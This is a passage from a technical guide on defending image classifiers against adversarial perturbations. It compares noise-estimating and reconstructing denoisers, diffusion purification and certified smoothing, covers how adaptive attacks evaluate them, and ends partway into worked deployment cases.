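5. Test with at least one classifier that did not guide the training, since a denoiser can learn to please the one that did.

Averages can still hide opposite failures in different images. Counting the attacked images in four groups prevents this:

| | Right label | Wrong label |
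|---|---|---|
| Closer to the clean image than before recovery | The defence worked as intended | The remaining perturbation still misleads the classifier |
| Further from the clean image than before recovery | The added errors are harmless or helpful | The defence lost important detail or added a harmful pattern |

A pixel-trained denoiser that suffers from error amplification will have many images in the top right group, and a logit-trained denoiser will have many in the bottom left.

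## Testing against an attacker who knows the defence

Most published accuracies for recovery methods come from oblivious attacks. These are convenient because an evaluator can reuse one set of attacked images for every defence, while an adaptive test needs a new attack each time. In *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, Athalye and Carlini (2018) call security against oblivious attacks "not useful", arguing that any serious attacker would consider that a defence might be in place. Carlini had helped to define the oblivious attacker in 2017 as an extremely weak opponent, to show that some defences failed even against it.

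Adaptive tests have since become common. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues reported that close to none of the new defences had such a test in 2017, a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by the time they wrote. They broke all thirteen defences they had picked from leading conferences, although nearly all had come with an adaptive test. Readers can therefore learn little from the label "adaptive" without details of how the evaluators ran the attack.

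### What an adaptive test needs

The attack has to use the gradient of the whole pipeline. If R is the recovery model and x̂ = R(x'), the chain rule gives

gradient at x' = (∂R/∂x')ᵀ · gradient of the classifier's loss at x̂

The matrix ∂R/∂x' measures how much each value of the recovered image R(x') changes when each value of the incoming image x' changes. In noise estimation, R(x') = x' − d̂(x'), so the matrix is I − ∂d̂/∂x', where I is the identity matrix. An attack that keeps only I ignores how the noise estimate d̂ changes as the attacker changes the image.

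Some defences contain a step without a useful gradient, such as rounding. Evaluators often handle this with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which runs the real defence forwards but uses a simpler function to compute the gradient. The simplest version treats the defence as the identity function when computing the gradient. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) finds that this works fairly well for blurring and JPEG compression, which keep most of the picture's structure. It works much less well for diffusion purifiers, which change even clean images considerably.

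Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, measured how much the approximation matters. They tested two diffusion purifiers and an energy-based model, which moves an image towards more plausible ones in 1,500 small, partly random steps. These are robust accuracies on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8 with a WideResNet-28-10 classifier:

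| Defence | BPDA | PGD with full gradients |
|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 86.08% | 41.76% |
| Diffusion purifier with discrete steps | 76.47% | 35.48% |
| Energy-based model | 49.80% | 6.08% |

Computing full gradients normally requires keeping the intermediate results of every step in memory. Gradient checkpointing stores only the image at each step and recomputes the rest when needed. In the energy-based test, checkpointing doubled the time but kept memory use constant. The ordinary method ran out of memory beyond 150 steps.

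An attack's gradient can also be incomplete without anyone noticing. *TARO* re-examines CLIPure, a defence that purifies an image by optimising it at test time. Each purification step uses its own gradient, which depends on the incoming image, and the attack's gradient can omit that dependence. When it was included, AutoAttack at ε = 8 on CIFAR-10 reduced the accuracy of CLIPure's two versions from 91.1% and 88.0% to 0.0%.

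If the defence uses random numbers, the attack should follow the gradient averaged over several runs, a technique called expectation over transformation (EOT). Averaging 20 independent runs reduces the random part of the gradient by a factor of about 4.5.

Randomness also affects the scoring. Suppose a defence mislabels an image on 5% of runs, whatever the attacker does. An evaluator who checks the label after each of 100 attack steps and counts any error as a success has a 99.4% chance of recording a success. Du and colleagues therefore save the final attacked images and score them separately, combining 50 runs per image. When they scored the images from an earlier attack, *DiffAttack* (2023), this way, DiffPure's accuracy was 61.57%, compared with the 46.88% first reported. A single run per image is also unreliable, as three trials on the same 60 images gave 48%, 57% and 58%.

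The attack also has to run until it stops improving. One of the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues examined was a group of classifiers. Its developers had tested it with only ten small attack steps, at ε = 2.6 on CIFAR-10. Tripling the step size lowered accuracy from 48% to 26%, and running 250 steps lowered it to 10%. Repeating the attack three times brought it to 7%, and a different attack brought it to 0%.

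Even a long attack can fail if its gradient contains no useful information, a problem called gradient masking. Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025) checked for this in *Keep It Real* by replacing the gradient through an image compressor with random numbers. At ε = 4, accuracy after 400 steps was 78.92% with the real gradient and 79.22% with the random one, so the real gradient was little better than random. Accuracy fell to 0.98% when they instead took the gradient from a U-Net trained to imitate the compressor, which showed that the compressor offered no real protection.

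*Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026), which tests purifiers on web pages read by AI agents, shows why a test report should include such checks. Continuing the attack to 180 steps and adding a restart lowered one purifier's accuracy by 2.5 points and another's by 15. Scoring with fresh random numbers changed the results by at most 2.6 points. At ε = 128, which is enough to turn any page grey, the two purifiers still had 30% and 35% accuracy. This suggests even the longer attack missed some perturbations that would have worked.

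A fixed list of attacks cannot replace testing against an attacker who knows the defence. Tramèr and colleagues point out that, for any given attack, someone can build a weak defence that stops it. AutoAttack had already been run on four of the thirteen defences they studied, and it only partly succeeded against two that they broke completely.

### What happened to the early defences

Athalye and Carlini ran ordinary PGD through Liao and colleagues' denoiser and the classifier behind it, using the released code and weights. On ImageNet at ε = 4, accuracy fell to 0%, compared with 75.2% under oblivious attacks of the same size. The attack could also make the system predict a wrong class of the attacker's choice every time. It needed no special technique, because the denoiser is a differentiable network without randomness.

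They also broke Pixel Deflection, which replaces random pixels with nearby ones and then denoises the image. They used BPDA for the replacement step and again reduced accuracy to 0%. To rule out luck, they counted a targeted attack as successful only if the chosen class came up in nine of ten runs. The attack still succeeded 97% of the time.

Later noise estimators remain vulnerable to attackers who know the defence. The PGD-trained version of FlowPure kept 1.17% accuracy on CIFAR-10. With their combined loss, Gong and colleagues restored 36% of labels under their adaptive attack.

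Early reconstruction models also failed. Carlini and Wagner defeated MagNet, the autoencoder defence, in 2017. A year later, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* reduced accuracy to 9% for PixelDefend on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8 and to 55% for Defense-GAN on MNIST. It also showed that Defense-GAN's generator can produce images that fool the classifier. This undermines the idea behind the method, because even a perfect search for the nearest generated image would leave such an image unchanged.

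Two of the thirteen defences from 2020 also rebuild the image. ME-Net discards random pixels and fills them in by assuming that the image, as a grid of numbers, has a simple structure. Its developers had tested it with BPDA but had not averaged over the random choice of pixels. An attack that did both reduced accuracy to 15% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8. Removing the reconstruction step didn't make the attack stronger, so the remaining robustness apparently came from the classifier, which had been trained on reconstructed images. The other defence keeps only the strongest wave patterns in an image and was meant to stop attacks that change a few pixels. Attackers needed to change a median of 14.8 pixels, about the same as the 15 for an undefended model.

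### Diffusion purification from 2022 to 2026

DiffPure's first evaluation used AutoAttack with the adjoint method, which treats purification as a continuous process and solves a second equation backwards to get the gradient. This takes little memory, but Lee and Kim objected in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* that the result depends on the numerical solver. They instead computed a surrogate gradient through a shorter version of the process. *ADBM* (2024) points out that this still isn't the full gradient. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) used exact gradients and found DiffPure and a guided purifier weaker than originally claimed.

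These are the main figures for DiffPure:

| Test | Dataset and classifier | ε | Attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure's own, 2022 | CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | 8 | AutoAttack, adjoint gradients | 70.64% |
| *DiffAttack*, 2023 | CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | 8 | DiffAttack, which also pushes intermediate images off course | 46.88% |
| Du and colleagues, 2026 | CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | 8 | Tuned PGD from AutoAttack, full gradients | 42.75% |
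| DiffPure's own, 2022 | ImageNet, ResNet50 | 4 | AutoAttack, adjoint gradients | 40.93% |
| Lee and Kim, 2023 | ImageNet, ResNet50 | 4 | PGD, surrogate gradients | 38.71% |
| Du and colleagues, 2026 | ImageNet, ResNet50 | 4 | PGD, full gradients | 22% |
| DiffPure's own, 2022 | ImageNet, WideResNet-50-2 | 4 | AutoAttack, adjoint gradients | 44.39% |
| Du and colleagues, 2026 | ImageNet, WideResNet-50-2 | 4 | PGD, full gradients | 34% |

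The newest results come from small samples of 510 CIFAR-10 images and 100 ImageNet images, so chance alone could shift the 42.75% on CIFAR-10 by about four points and the 22% on ImageNet by about eight. These margins are too small to explain the fall from 70.64% on CIFAR-10 or from 40.93% on ImageNet with ResNet50, but the difference for WideResNet-50-2 is less certain.

Combining many runs of the purifier does not help against these attacks. On CIFAR-10, going from one run to 50 raised clean accuracy from 89.00% to 93.33% but lowered robust accuracy from 45.69% to 42.75%. Combining runs makes the most common answer more certain, and that answer is wrong for a successfully attacked image.

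Lee and Kim also proposed their own purifier, which reached 42.15% accuracy on ImageNet at ε = 4 under their PGD attack. Räber and colleagues attacked a weaker version, with nine diffusion steps, at ε = 8. They started with 64 images that this version classified correctly and ran PGD for 100 steps. Over the second half of the attack, accuracy averaged 28.1%, with a minimum of 21.9%, and only 14.1% of the images were never misclassified. Because the test excluded images the system initially got wrong, the 28.1% average corresponds to about 20% over all images.

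Some recent results still rest on approximate gradients. *PurSAMERE* (2026) reports 69.08% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8 under BPDA with fixed random numbers, far above the earlier best of 39.16% in the same test. BPDA overstated DiffPure's accuracy by 44 points, so the PurSAMERE figure needs confirmation with full gradients. Nguyen and colleagues average over 20 runs but test on only 512 images because of the computation required.

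### Realistic reconstructions are harder to attack

Räber and colleagues studied image compressors as defences. A learned compressor encodes a picture in fewer numbers and decodes it again, much like an autoencoder with a bottleneck. Its training loss is

loss = rate + λ · distortion − β · realism

Rate is the number of bits needed to store the image, and distortion is how much the output differs from the original. Realism is how closely the outputs as a group resemble natural images. If a realistic compressor loses the exact texture of some leaves, it generates a plausible texture whose pixels may differ from the original.

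One of the compressors, CRDR, lets the user change β within a single network, so the experimenters could vary realism while keeping the architecture the same. They tested it on 5,000 ImageNet photographs at ε = 4, with full gradients and a ResNet50 classifier:

| PGD steps | Low realism | High realism |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 46.14% | 62.02% |
| 10 | 16.24% | 36.10% |
| 50 | 9.38% | 23.30% |
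| 100 | 8.24% | 20.84% |
| 400 | 7.68% | 19.22% |

The realistic version is also more accurate on clean images, which accounts for part of its lead. But it also keeps a larger share of its clean accuracy after 400 steps, 31% compared with 17% for the other version. The advantage shrinks for larger attacks, and at ε = 16 the realistic version falls to 1.30%.

The team argues that gradient masking doesn't explain the difference. The loss is about equally uneven across perturbations in both versions, and gradients from an imitating U-Net worked no better than the real ones at ε = 4. But some masking remains. When CRDR processes an image several times in a row, an attack through fewer rounds works better than one through all of them. The study also leaves out diffusion-based compressors, which are the most realistic but take too much computation to attack.

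Repeated JPEG compression shows how much gradient masking can distort a test. The team ran each image through JPEG 50 times. An attack through all 50 rounds at ε = 8 left accuracy at 67.92%, because the extra rounds made the gradient useless. An attack through a single round reduced accuracy to 7.10%.

### Does one approach hold up better?

On ImageNet at ε = 4, PGD through the whole pipeline reduces accuracy to 0% for the noise estimator of Liao and colleagues, 19% for the realistic compressor, and 22% or 34% for DiffPure, depending on the classifier. Reconstruction has therefore held up better. This may be because reconstruction can work without an accurate estimate of d. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* finds that purifiers rarely restore the classifier's original response to an image and more often suppress the perturbation's effect or redirect it consistently,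 neither of which requires such an estimate.

The comparison is unfair, though, because the estimator processes an image in one pass without randomness, so an attacker can compute an exact gradient with little computation. By contrast, Räber and colleagues needed two high-end A100 processors for two days to attack 64 images through nine diffusion steps. Fewer people can run such tests, and those who do use fewer images and steps. DiffPure's accuracy has also fallen as attackers' gradients have improved, so 22% is better read as an upper limit.

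A long random process does not by itself protect against attack, as the 6.08% for the energy-based model shows. It is unclear how much of DiffPure's advantage comes from reconstructing the image, because nobody has attacked an estimator and a reconstruction model that share the same architecture and randomness.

Adversarially trained classifiers do at least as well. When Räber and colleagues placed CRDR in front of eleven of the best, it lowered the accuracy of every one, with or without an attack. At ε = 4, the strongest classifier's accuracy fell from 70.66% to 66.76%. The compressor may discard details that these classifiers have learned to rely on.

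### Attacking the denoiser itself

An attacker can also try to degrade the recovered image instead of changing the predicted label. In *Evaluating Similitude and Robustness of Deep Image Denoising Models via Adversarial Attack*, Ning, Sun and colleagues (2023) started with images containing Gaussian noise of standard deviation 25 and added changes that made the denoiser's output as bad as possible. These changes were capped at about 3 pixel levels, too small to see under the noise.

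DnCNN, trained for that one noise level, lost 0.8 dB on average. The version trained for a range of noise levels lost 4.0 dB, from 29.8 to 25.8 dB. The two perform almost identically on ordinary noise, so standard benchmarks don't show that the more flexible model is more vulnerable to attack. The flexible model's mean pixel error rose from 5.8 levels to 9.9, so its output moved by at least 4.1 levels on average in response to an input change of at most about 3.

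Images made to attack DnCNN also lowered the PSNR of three other denoisers by 0.7 to 0.9 dB, so keeping a denoiser secret offers limited protection. Training DnCNN on equal numbers of ordinary and attacked images reduced its PSNR drop under attack from 0.8 to 0.1 dB, without worsening its results on ordinary noise.

Shukla and Nair (2026), in *Provably Contractive and High-Quality Denoisers for Convergent Restoration*, try to rule out such amplification by design. A denoiser D is contractive if

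‖D(x + δ) − D(x)‖ ≤ L · ‖δ‖, with L below 1

so its output always changes less than its input. Their network has 30 layers. Each one shrinks fine detail towards zero and then applies filters scaled so that they can't enlarge a difference beyond a set limit. A chain of contractive layers is itself contractive. The proof varies the input of each layer but treats the original noisy image as fixed, although that image also enters every layer. A guarantee against changes to the photograph therefore seems to need a further argument. In their experiments, the output did change far less under attack than those of DnCNN and Restormer, a leading denoiser.

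This stability reduces quality somewhat. On colour images the network typically scores 0.8 to 1.5 dB below Restormer, although the best earlier denoisers with this kind of guarantee scored another 1.3 to 2.7 dB lower.

Contraction alone doesn't protect a classifier. A denoiser that multiplied every pixel by 0.99 would be contractive but would leave 99% of the perturbation. Contraction becomes useful if the classifier's label is also guaranteed not to change within a distance r of the recovered image, because then no perturbation shorter than r can change the label of the whole system. Shukla and Nair test image quality but not classification.

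### Certified recovery

In denoised smoothing, Salman and colleagues add noise to copies of an image, denoise them, and label the image by a vote over the results. No perturbation shorter than R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)) can change the vote, even if the attacker knows everything about the system. Here p_A and p_B are the probabilities of the two most common classes, which have to be estimated from a sample. Verma, Subramanyam and colleagues (2023) explain in *Certified Zeroth-order Black-Box Defense with Robust UNet Denoiser* that the calculation therefore uses a lower limit for p_A and an upper limit for p_B. The certificate is then correct with high probability, but not with certainty.

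With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, R is 0.64 on a 0-to-1 pixel scale. A CIFAR-10 perturbation that changes every pixel value by the full ε = 8 has a length of 1.74, so this certificate covers such attacks only up to about ε = 2.9. For a 224 × 224 ImageNet photograph, the same R covers them only up to about ε = 0.4.

A larger σ extends the guarantee but hides more of the picture. At σ = 0.5 the noise has a standard deviation of 128 levels, and the classifier has to recognise the image from what the denoiser can recover. More copies help only up to a point. If all 100,000 copies received the same label, the lower limit for p_A at 99.9% confidence would be 0.99993, and R would be 1.9 at this σ.

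Either kind of recovery can serve as the denoiser. Verma and colleagues use a U-Net that outputs a correction to the noisy image, and they train it without access to the classifier's weights or gradients. They report beating earlier methods with the same restriction by 35% on CIFAR-10 and by 20.61% on STL-10, which has larger images.

A diffusion model also fits the scheme because it has learned to remove Gaussian noise of every strength. The builder picks the step at which the model's noise matches σ. For σ = 0.5, this is the step where ᾱ = 0.5 if the model's pixels run from −1 to 1. DiffPure has no such certificate because it classifies one purified image instead of taking a vote with known error limits. Running its full process 100,000 times at 4.13 seconds each would take almost five days per image, so certified versions denoise in a single step.

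In 2022, Nicholas Carlini, Florian Tramèr and others combined a ready-made diffusion model with a standard classifier in this way. They certified 71% accuracy on ImageNet against perturbations of length up to 0.5, 30 points better than the original denoised smoothing. Within that limit, an attacker can change one pixel value by 127 levels, or every value by about a third of a level. The attacks at ε = 4 that reduced DiffPure's accuracy to 22% can be twelve times as long.

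## Choosing one approach or combining them

Noise estimation suits a defender who knows the attack, expects a small additive change and needs an answer within milliseconds. Image reconstruction suits a defender who doesn't know the attack but can spend seconds on each image. Neither is a safe choice against an attacker who can compute gradients through the whole system, and adversarially trained classifiers do at least as well against such an attacker. Many systems fall between these cases, and some published methods combine the two approaches.

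### Six questions

The order matters because an early answer can rule out an approach that a later answer would favour.

1. Is the attack type known? A noise estimator needs attacked images to train on, and any network that learns from attacks may fail on new ones. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Generalizability of Image-to-Image Translation for Enhanced Adversarial Defense*, trained six copies of a reconstruction network on one attack each and tested them on ImageNet at ε = 2.55. The copy trained on PGD reached 71.1% accuracy under PGD but 27.8% under AutoAttack. The copy trained on AutoAttack stayed between 64.5% and 72.1% under all seven attacks, although its clean accuracy was about three points lower. If the attack is unknown, a purifier trained only on clean images is the better starting point.

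2. Is the change additive? Subtraction doesn't suit blur, stickers or warping. Ordinary purification copes better but not well. On traffic signs in the *NAPPure* experiments, DiffPure kept 60.7% accuracy under an additive attack and 21.9% under a warping attack. A defender who can name the likely distortions should estimate them together with the image.

3. How large may ε be? Within its training range, a noise estimator usually does less harm to clean images and leaves a smaller pixel error. The error of a reconstruction model depends less on ε, which favours it for large attacks. If sizes vary widely, the system can treat weakly and strongly attacked images differently.

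4. Will people look at the recovered image? If so, a noise estimator trained on pixel error is the safer choice, since a generative model can invent details. The builder can also clip every value of d̂ to the range from −ε to ε. If the attack really stays within that cap, clipping never increases the error. If only the classifier receives the image, a loss on its logits gives much better accuracy under oblivious attacks.

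5. How much clean accuracy and time can the system spend? Suppose a stronger setting gains r points of robust accuracy and loses c points of clean accuracy. If a share p of the images are attacked, and a successful attack does k times as much harm as an ordinary error, the stronger setting pays off when p · k · r is larger than (1 − p) · c. The *PurSAMERE* results on CIFAR-10 give an example. One increase in purification strength lowered clean accuracy from 91.18% to 88.45% and raised robust accuracy from 48.17% to 63.35%. With k = 1, it pays off if more than 15% of images are attacked, and with k = 10, if more than 1.8% are. The next increase cost almost the same clean accuracy but gained only 5.7 points, so the thresholds rise to 33% and 4.6%. The robust figures come from BPDA, so the real gains may be smaller.

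6. Can the classifier be retrained? If it can, adversarial training should be the first option, and recovery has to show that it adds something. If it can't, recovery is one of the few defences available.

### What denoisers cost

In the master's thesis *Emulated Autoencoder*, Le (2022) measured the computing resources that several denoisers used on the same machine. Three were networks that learned to rebuild clean images from slightly noisy ones. One, a variational autoencoder, encodes each image as a probability distribution and decodes a random sample from it. The other methods need no training. Total variation minimisation smooths an image while keeping its main edges, and Le's own method shrinks the image and enlarges it again.

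The last column gives the approximate drop in F1 score on clean CIFAR-10 images. F1 combines precision and recall, and Le averaged it over the classes. Training times are averages over three datasets.

| Method | Training | 1,000 images, CPU | 1,000 images, GPU | Clean F1 lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shrinking and enlarging | None | 0.45 s | 0.023 s | 4 points |
| JPEG compression | None | 2.25 s | Not measured | 4 points |
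| Total variation minimisation | None | 329 s | Not measured | 4 points |
| Autoencoder | 8.1 hours | 109 s | 3.2 s | Almost none |
| U-Net | 8.3 hours | 471 s | 7.7 s | Almost none |
| Variational autoencoder | 22.1 hours | 8,388 s | 3.0 s | 6 points |
| ResNet-50 classifier, for comparison | – | 91.5 s | 3.7 s | – |

The processor can affect running time more than the choice of method does. The variational autoencoder is slightly faster than the classifier on a GPU, but takes more than eight seconds per image on a CPU. The autoencoder was also the most robust of these denoisers when the attack took the denoiser into account. Averaged over all the tests, shrinking and enlarging the image achieved 85% of the autoencoder's robust score in 0.8% of its GPU time.

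Le also tried denoisers in sequence. Shrinking and enlarging an image before JPEG compression raised robust F1 by about 10 points over either method alone, but only against attacks that took the denoisers into account. Those attacks treated the denoisers as the identity function when computing gradients. A longer chain makes that approximation less accurate, so some of the gain may come from a weaker attack.

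Among newer methods, the full network of Zhang, Yao and colleagues takes 3.5 milliseconds per CIFAR-10 image, while the fast diffusion purifier of Huang and colleagues takes 200 milliseconds per image. Diffusion has become much faster since DiffPure, but a network that processes the image once is still the obvious choice for a service that handles many images.

### Grading images by perturbation size

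Reconstructing every image wastes time and damages clean ones. Zhu, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Example Defense via Perturbation Grading Strategy*, therefore reconstruct only those that seem heavily attacked:

1. Find patches of the image with little texture and estimate the noise level from how much they vary.
2. If the estimate is below 2.13, compress the image lightly as a JPEG and flip it left to right. A classifier usually recognises a mirrored object, but the flip breaks up the pattern of the perturbation.
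3. If the estimate is higher, first fit an untrained network to the image for 400 steps, as in the deep image prior. Then apply the compression and the flip.

The threshold is the noise level at which compression and flipping alone gave 50% accuracy on 500 test images. Stopping the network after 400 steps leaves some of the perturbation in place, but the network only has to make a large perturbation small.

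Zhu and colleagues tested the method on ImageNet photographs that a ResNet152 classifier had labelled correctly, using attacks on the classifier alone. DIPDefend, in the second row, reconstructs every image with an untrained network. The accuracies are percentages:

| Defence | Clean | PGD, ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 86 | 59 | 64 | 50 | 37 |
| DIPDefend | 79 | 60 | 69 | 60 | 38 |
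| Grading | 94 | 66 | 72 | 66 | 65 |

Grading also cut the run time from 31.0 to 13.6 seconds, apparently per image. It lost its lead in accuracy when the attacks were computed on ResNet152 and transferred to another classifier, VGG19. Under PGD, grading reached 61% and DIPDefend 65% at ε = 8, and the two were equal at ε = 4 and 16. Grading's advantage on these transferred attacks is therefore mainly speed.

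The noise estimate is a weak point because it comes only from smooth patches. An attacker could leave those alone and concentrate the perturbation in textured areas. Zhu and colleagues didn't test such an attack. They do warn that flipping can change the meaning of images containing numbers, and the same would apply to a road sign with an arrow.

Newer methods apply the same idea within diffusion purification. *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* grades whole images, and Pei and colleagues grade regions within an image.

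### Estimating the image and the distortion together

*NAPPure* writes the attacked image as x' = T(x, a). T is a known kind of distortion, such as blur, and a stands for its unknown settings, such as the exact blurring filter. The method searches for the clean image and the settings together:

minimise over x and a: ‖D(x + σn) − x‖² + λ₁ · φ(a) + λ₂ · ‖x' − T(x, a)‖²

The first term is small if x resembles a clean image, as measured by the diffusion model's denoiser D after adding Gaussian noise σn to x. The second penalises strong distortions, and the third requires that distorting x reproduces the attacked image. The search starts from x' and a setting of a that leaves the image unchanged, then updates x and a in turn for 500 steps.

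For blur, *a* is a small grid of filter weights. For warping, it is a shift for every pixel. For a patch, it consists of a pattern, a position and a size. Position and size have no useful gradient, so *NAPPure* trains a network to imitate the effect of pasting in a patch.

These are the robust accuracies, in percent, on 512 images from GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs in 43 classes:

| Attack | No defence | DiffPure | NAPPure, type known | NAPPure, type unknown |
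|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blur | 57.4 | 61.5 | 86.9 | 76.2 |
| Patch of 7 × 7 pixels | 13.7 | 46.3 | 74.2 | 57.2 |
| Warping | 1.6 | 21.9 | 51.4 | 37.4 |
| Additive, ε = 24 | 3.1 | 60.7 | 83.2 | 66.4 |

In the last column, the defender knows only that the attack is one of these four types. This version combines all four distortions and learns how much of each to use. Its accuracy on clean images was 93.8%, compared with 95.1% without a defence. It also did best when one attack used all four distortions, with 54.5% accuracy against 30.0% for DiffPure. On CIFAR-10, most of the benefit came from knowing the type of attack. The version given the attack type reached 68.6%, while the combined version averaged 59.7% and DiffPure 57.8%.

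For an additive attack, T(x, a) is simply x + a, and a is an estimate of the perturbation. If the method penalises a by its squared length, the best a for any given x is a fixed fraction of x' − x. Substituting it leaves

‖D(x + σn) − x‖² + (λ₁λ₂ / (λ₁ + λ₂)) · ‖x' − x‖²

This is ordinary purification with a fidelity term, so estimating an additive perturbation jointly with the image is the same as reconstructing the image alone. The fidelity term still seems to help. Under the additive attack on CIFAR-10, a purifier that uses only the first term reached 70.1%, compared with 82.8% for *NAPPure*.

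The two weights need careful tuning. For warped traffic signs, accuracy was 57% at the best setting and fell to 6% when λ₁ was a hundred times larger. *NAPPure* chose the weights using attacked images, so the defence isn't independent of the attack. The paper calls its attacks white-box, but DiffPure keeps 79.1% accuracy in its additive test on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8, far above the 42.75% that remained under an attack with full gradients. The *NAPPure* attacks probably didn't exploit the purifiers fully, although the two tests used different diffusion models.

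Dictionary learning also separates an image from what doesn't belong in it. It represents an input x as a sum of a few learned patterns, and the residual is whatever those patterns can't reproduce. Hou, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Adversarial Robustness and Generalization with Dictionary Structure*, solve this problem inside the classifier:

minimise over z: (β/2) · ‖x − Az‖² + ((1 − β)/2) · ‖x − Az‖₁ + λ · ‖z‖₁

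Az is the sum of the patterns weighted by their strengths z, and ‖·‖₁ is the sum of absolute values. Earlier versions used only the squared residual, where an error of 8 counts 64 times as much as an error of 1, so the patterns shift to fit large errors. With absolute values, an error of 8 counts only eight times as much, so more of the attack can stay in the residual. The network learns the balance β separately for each layer.

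This calculation replaces every convolutional layer of the classifier and doesn't output a recovered image or an estimate of d, so only someone who can retrain the classifier can use it. With the squared residual alone and ordinary training, accuracy on CIFAR-10 under adaptive PGD at ε = 8 was at most 0.13%. The new version, combined with a strong form of adversarial training, raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 53.2% to 59.1% and clean accuracy from 86.0% to 86.8%. Training took 15.2 GPU hours, about 10% longer than with the squared residual.

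### Stitching intermediate images

The difficulty with the deep image prior is knowing when to stop the fitting. Ding, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Delving into Deep Image Prior for Adversarial Defense*, use the classifier to find the useful part of the process:

1. Fit the network for 1,000 steps on CIFAR-10 or 3,000 on ImageNet, and classify 200 of the intermediate images.
2. Find neighbouring images with different labels, ignoring any that still look too unlike the input.
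3. Mix each pair in the proportion that gives the two labels equal scores. The result, x_b, lies on the boundary between the classes.
4. Move it away from the attacked image: x_m = x_b + 0.5 · (x_b − x').
5. Average the last 15 images made this way. This reduces the errors that differ from one image to the next.

The fourth step adds noise estimation to a reconstruction by using x' − x_b as an estimate of the perturbation. If a pixel is 128 in the input image and 124 in the boundary image, the step moves it to 122.

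On ImageNet at ε = 8, the method raised accuracy under PGD from 0% to 67.8%, compared with 49.1% for DIPDefend. It lowered clean accuracy from 90.3% to 84.5%, while DIPDefend lowered it to 73.0%. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was lower on clean images (85.6%) than on images attacked at ε = 2 (87.5%), probably because the fourth step moves every image away from the input, which is the wrong direction if the input is clean.

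Ding and colleagues also tested attacks that take the defence into account. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 4 and 8, their method beat the other defences by about 10 to 50 points under the simplest version of BPDA. It also did best under an attack that uses only the system's labels and makes up to 2,500 queries, but neither attack used the full gradient. The method is also slow. At the speed Zhu and colleagues measured for a similar network, 3,000 steps would take about three minutes per image.

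### Residual blocks and retrained classifiers

The network of Zhang, Yao and colleagues outputs the whole image, but its inner layers learn corrections. It is a U-Net that trains against a second network, which judges whether each patch of the result looks real. The loss also includes pixel error and differences in the features of an image-recognition network. Each encoder layer has seven residual blocks, and each block computes

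output = h + F(h)

where h is the block's input and F is a small network. If part of the image needs no change, F can output zero there.

The residual blocks raised accuracy under PGD from 79.8% to 92.9% on CIFAR-10 and from 58.9% to 69.8% on ImageNet. Using more than seven blocks per layer brought little further improvement. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the shortcut, because the version with residual blocks also has many more layers. The 92.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10 is higher than the classifier's 89.6% on clean images, so the generator may be getting information about the label from the attack. On ImageNet, the defence lowered the clean accuracy of three classifiers by 0.7 to 4.6 points.

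A builder who can retrain the classifier can also adapt it to the recovery model's errors. *Trans-defense* (Pramanick, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) first trains a denoiser on the image and the fine detail that a wavelet transform extracts from it. It then freezes the denoiser and retrains the classifier on denoised attacked images. On CIFAR-10, retraining raised accuracy from 74.8% to 83.3% under PGD and from 68.8% to 84.0% under a momentum version of FGSM.

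Their tables list only the original classifier's clean accuracy, 92.1%, so it is unclear how much the defense lowers accuracy on unattacked images. They report no attack on the denoiser and classifier together. Retraining may still help against such an attack, as it seems to have done for ME-Net.

### How well each recommendation has been tested

| Recommendation | Most demanding test |
|---|---|
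| Estimate the noise if the attack is known and small | The advantage appears only in oblivious tests, and adaptive attacks leave 0 to 1% accuracy in the cases tested |
| Train on the classifier's logits | The large gain appears only in oblivious tests |
| Grade images by perturbation size, as Zhu and colleagues do | Oblivious and transferred attacks only |
| Add residual blocks to the generator | Oblivious attacks only |
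| Retrain the classifier on recovered images, as in *Trans-defense* | Oblivious attacks only |
| Estimate image and distortion together | Attacks labelled white-box but probably incomplete |
| Stitch intermediate images | Approximate gradients and label queries |
| Vary diffusion noise by region | Adaptive PGD, averaged over random runs |
| Purify with diffusion if the attack is unknown | Full gradients, which leave 22 to 34% accuracy on ImageNet at ε = 4 |
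| Build dictionary learning into the classifier | Adaptive PGD and AutoAttack |

### Case 1: a fast filter

Suppose a website has to classify 80 uploaded photographs a second on one graphics processor. Its operators have seen only FGSM and PGD attacks with ε no larger than 4, computed on a public copy of the classifier.

The attack is known, additive and small, so all three answers favour noise estimation. The operators train a U-Net on both attacks, with ε drawn from 0 to about 6 so that the training data includes clean images. Nobody will look at the recovered images, so they train the network with a loss on the classifier's logits.

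At 80 images a second, the system has 12.5 milliseconds per image. Le measured 11.4 milliseconds for a U-Net and a ResNet-50 together, which just fits. A purifier that needs 0.2 seconds per image could handle only five images a second. The closest published result is from Liao and colleagues, who report 75.2% accuracy under oblivious attacks at ε = 4 and a drop of only half a percentage point in clean accuracy.

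That protection works only if attackers ignore the filter, since an adaptive attack reduced the same denoiser's accuracy to 0%. If the operators expect attackers to adapt and can replace the classifier, they should use an adversarially trained one. It adds no delay, but it will probably make more mistakes on ordinary photographs.

### Case 2: an offline check

Now suppose an archive wants to check 10,000 photographs over a weekend. Nobody knows whether any of them have been attacked, or how strongly.

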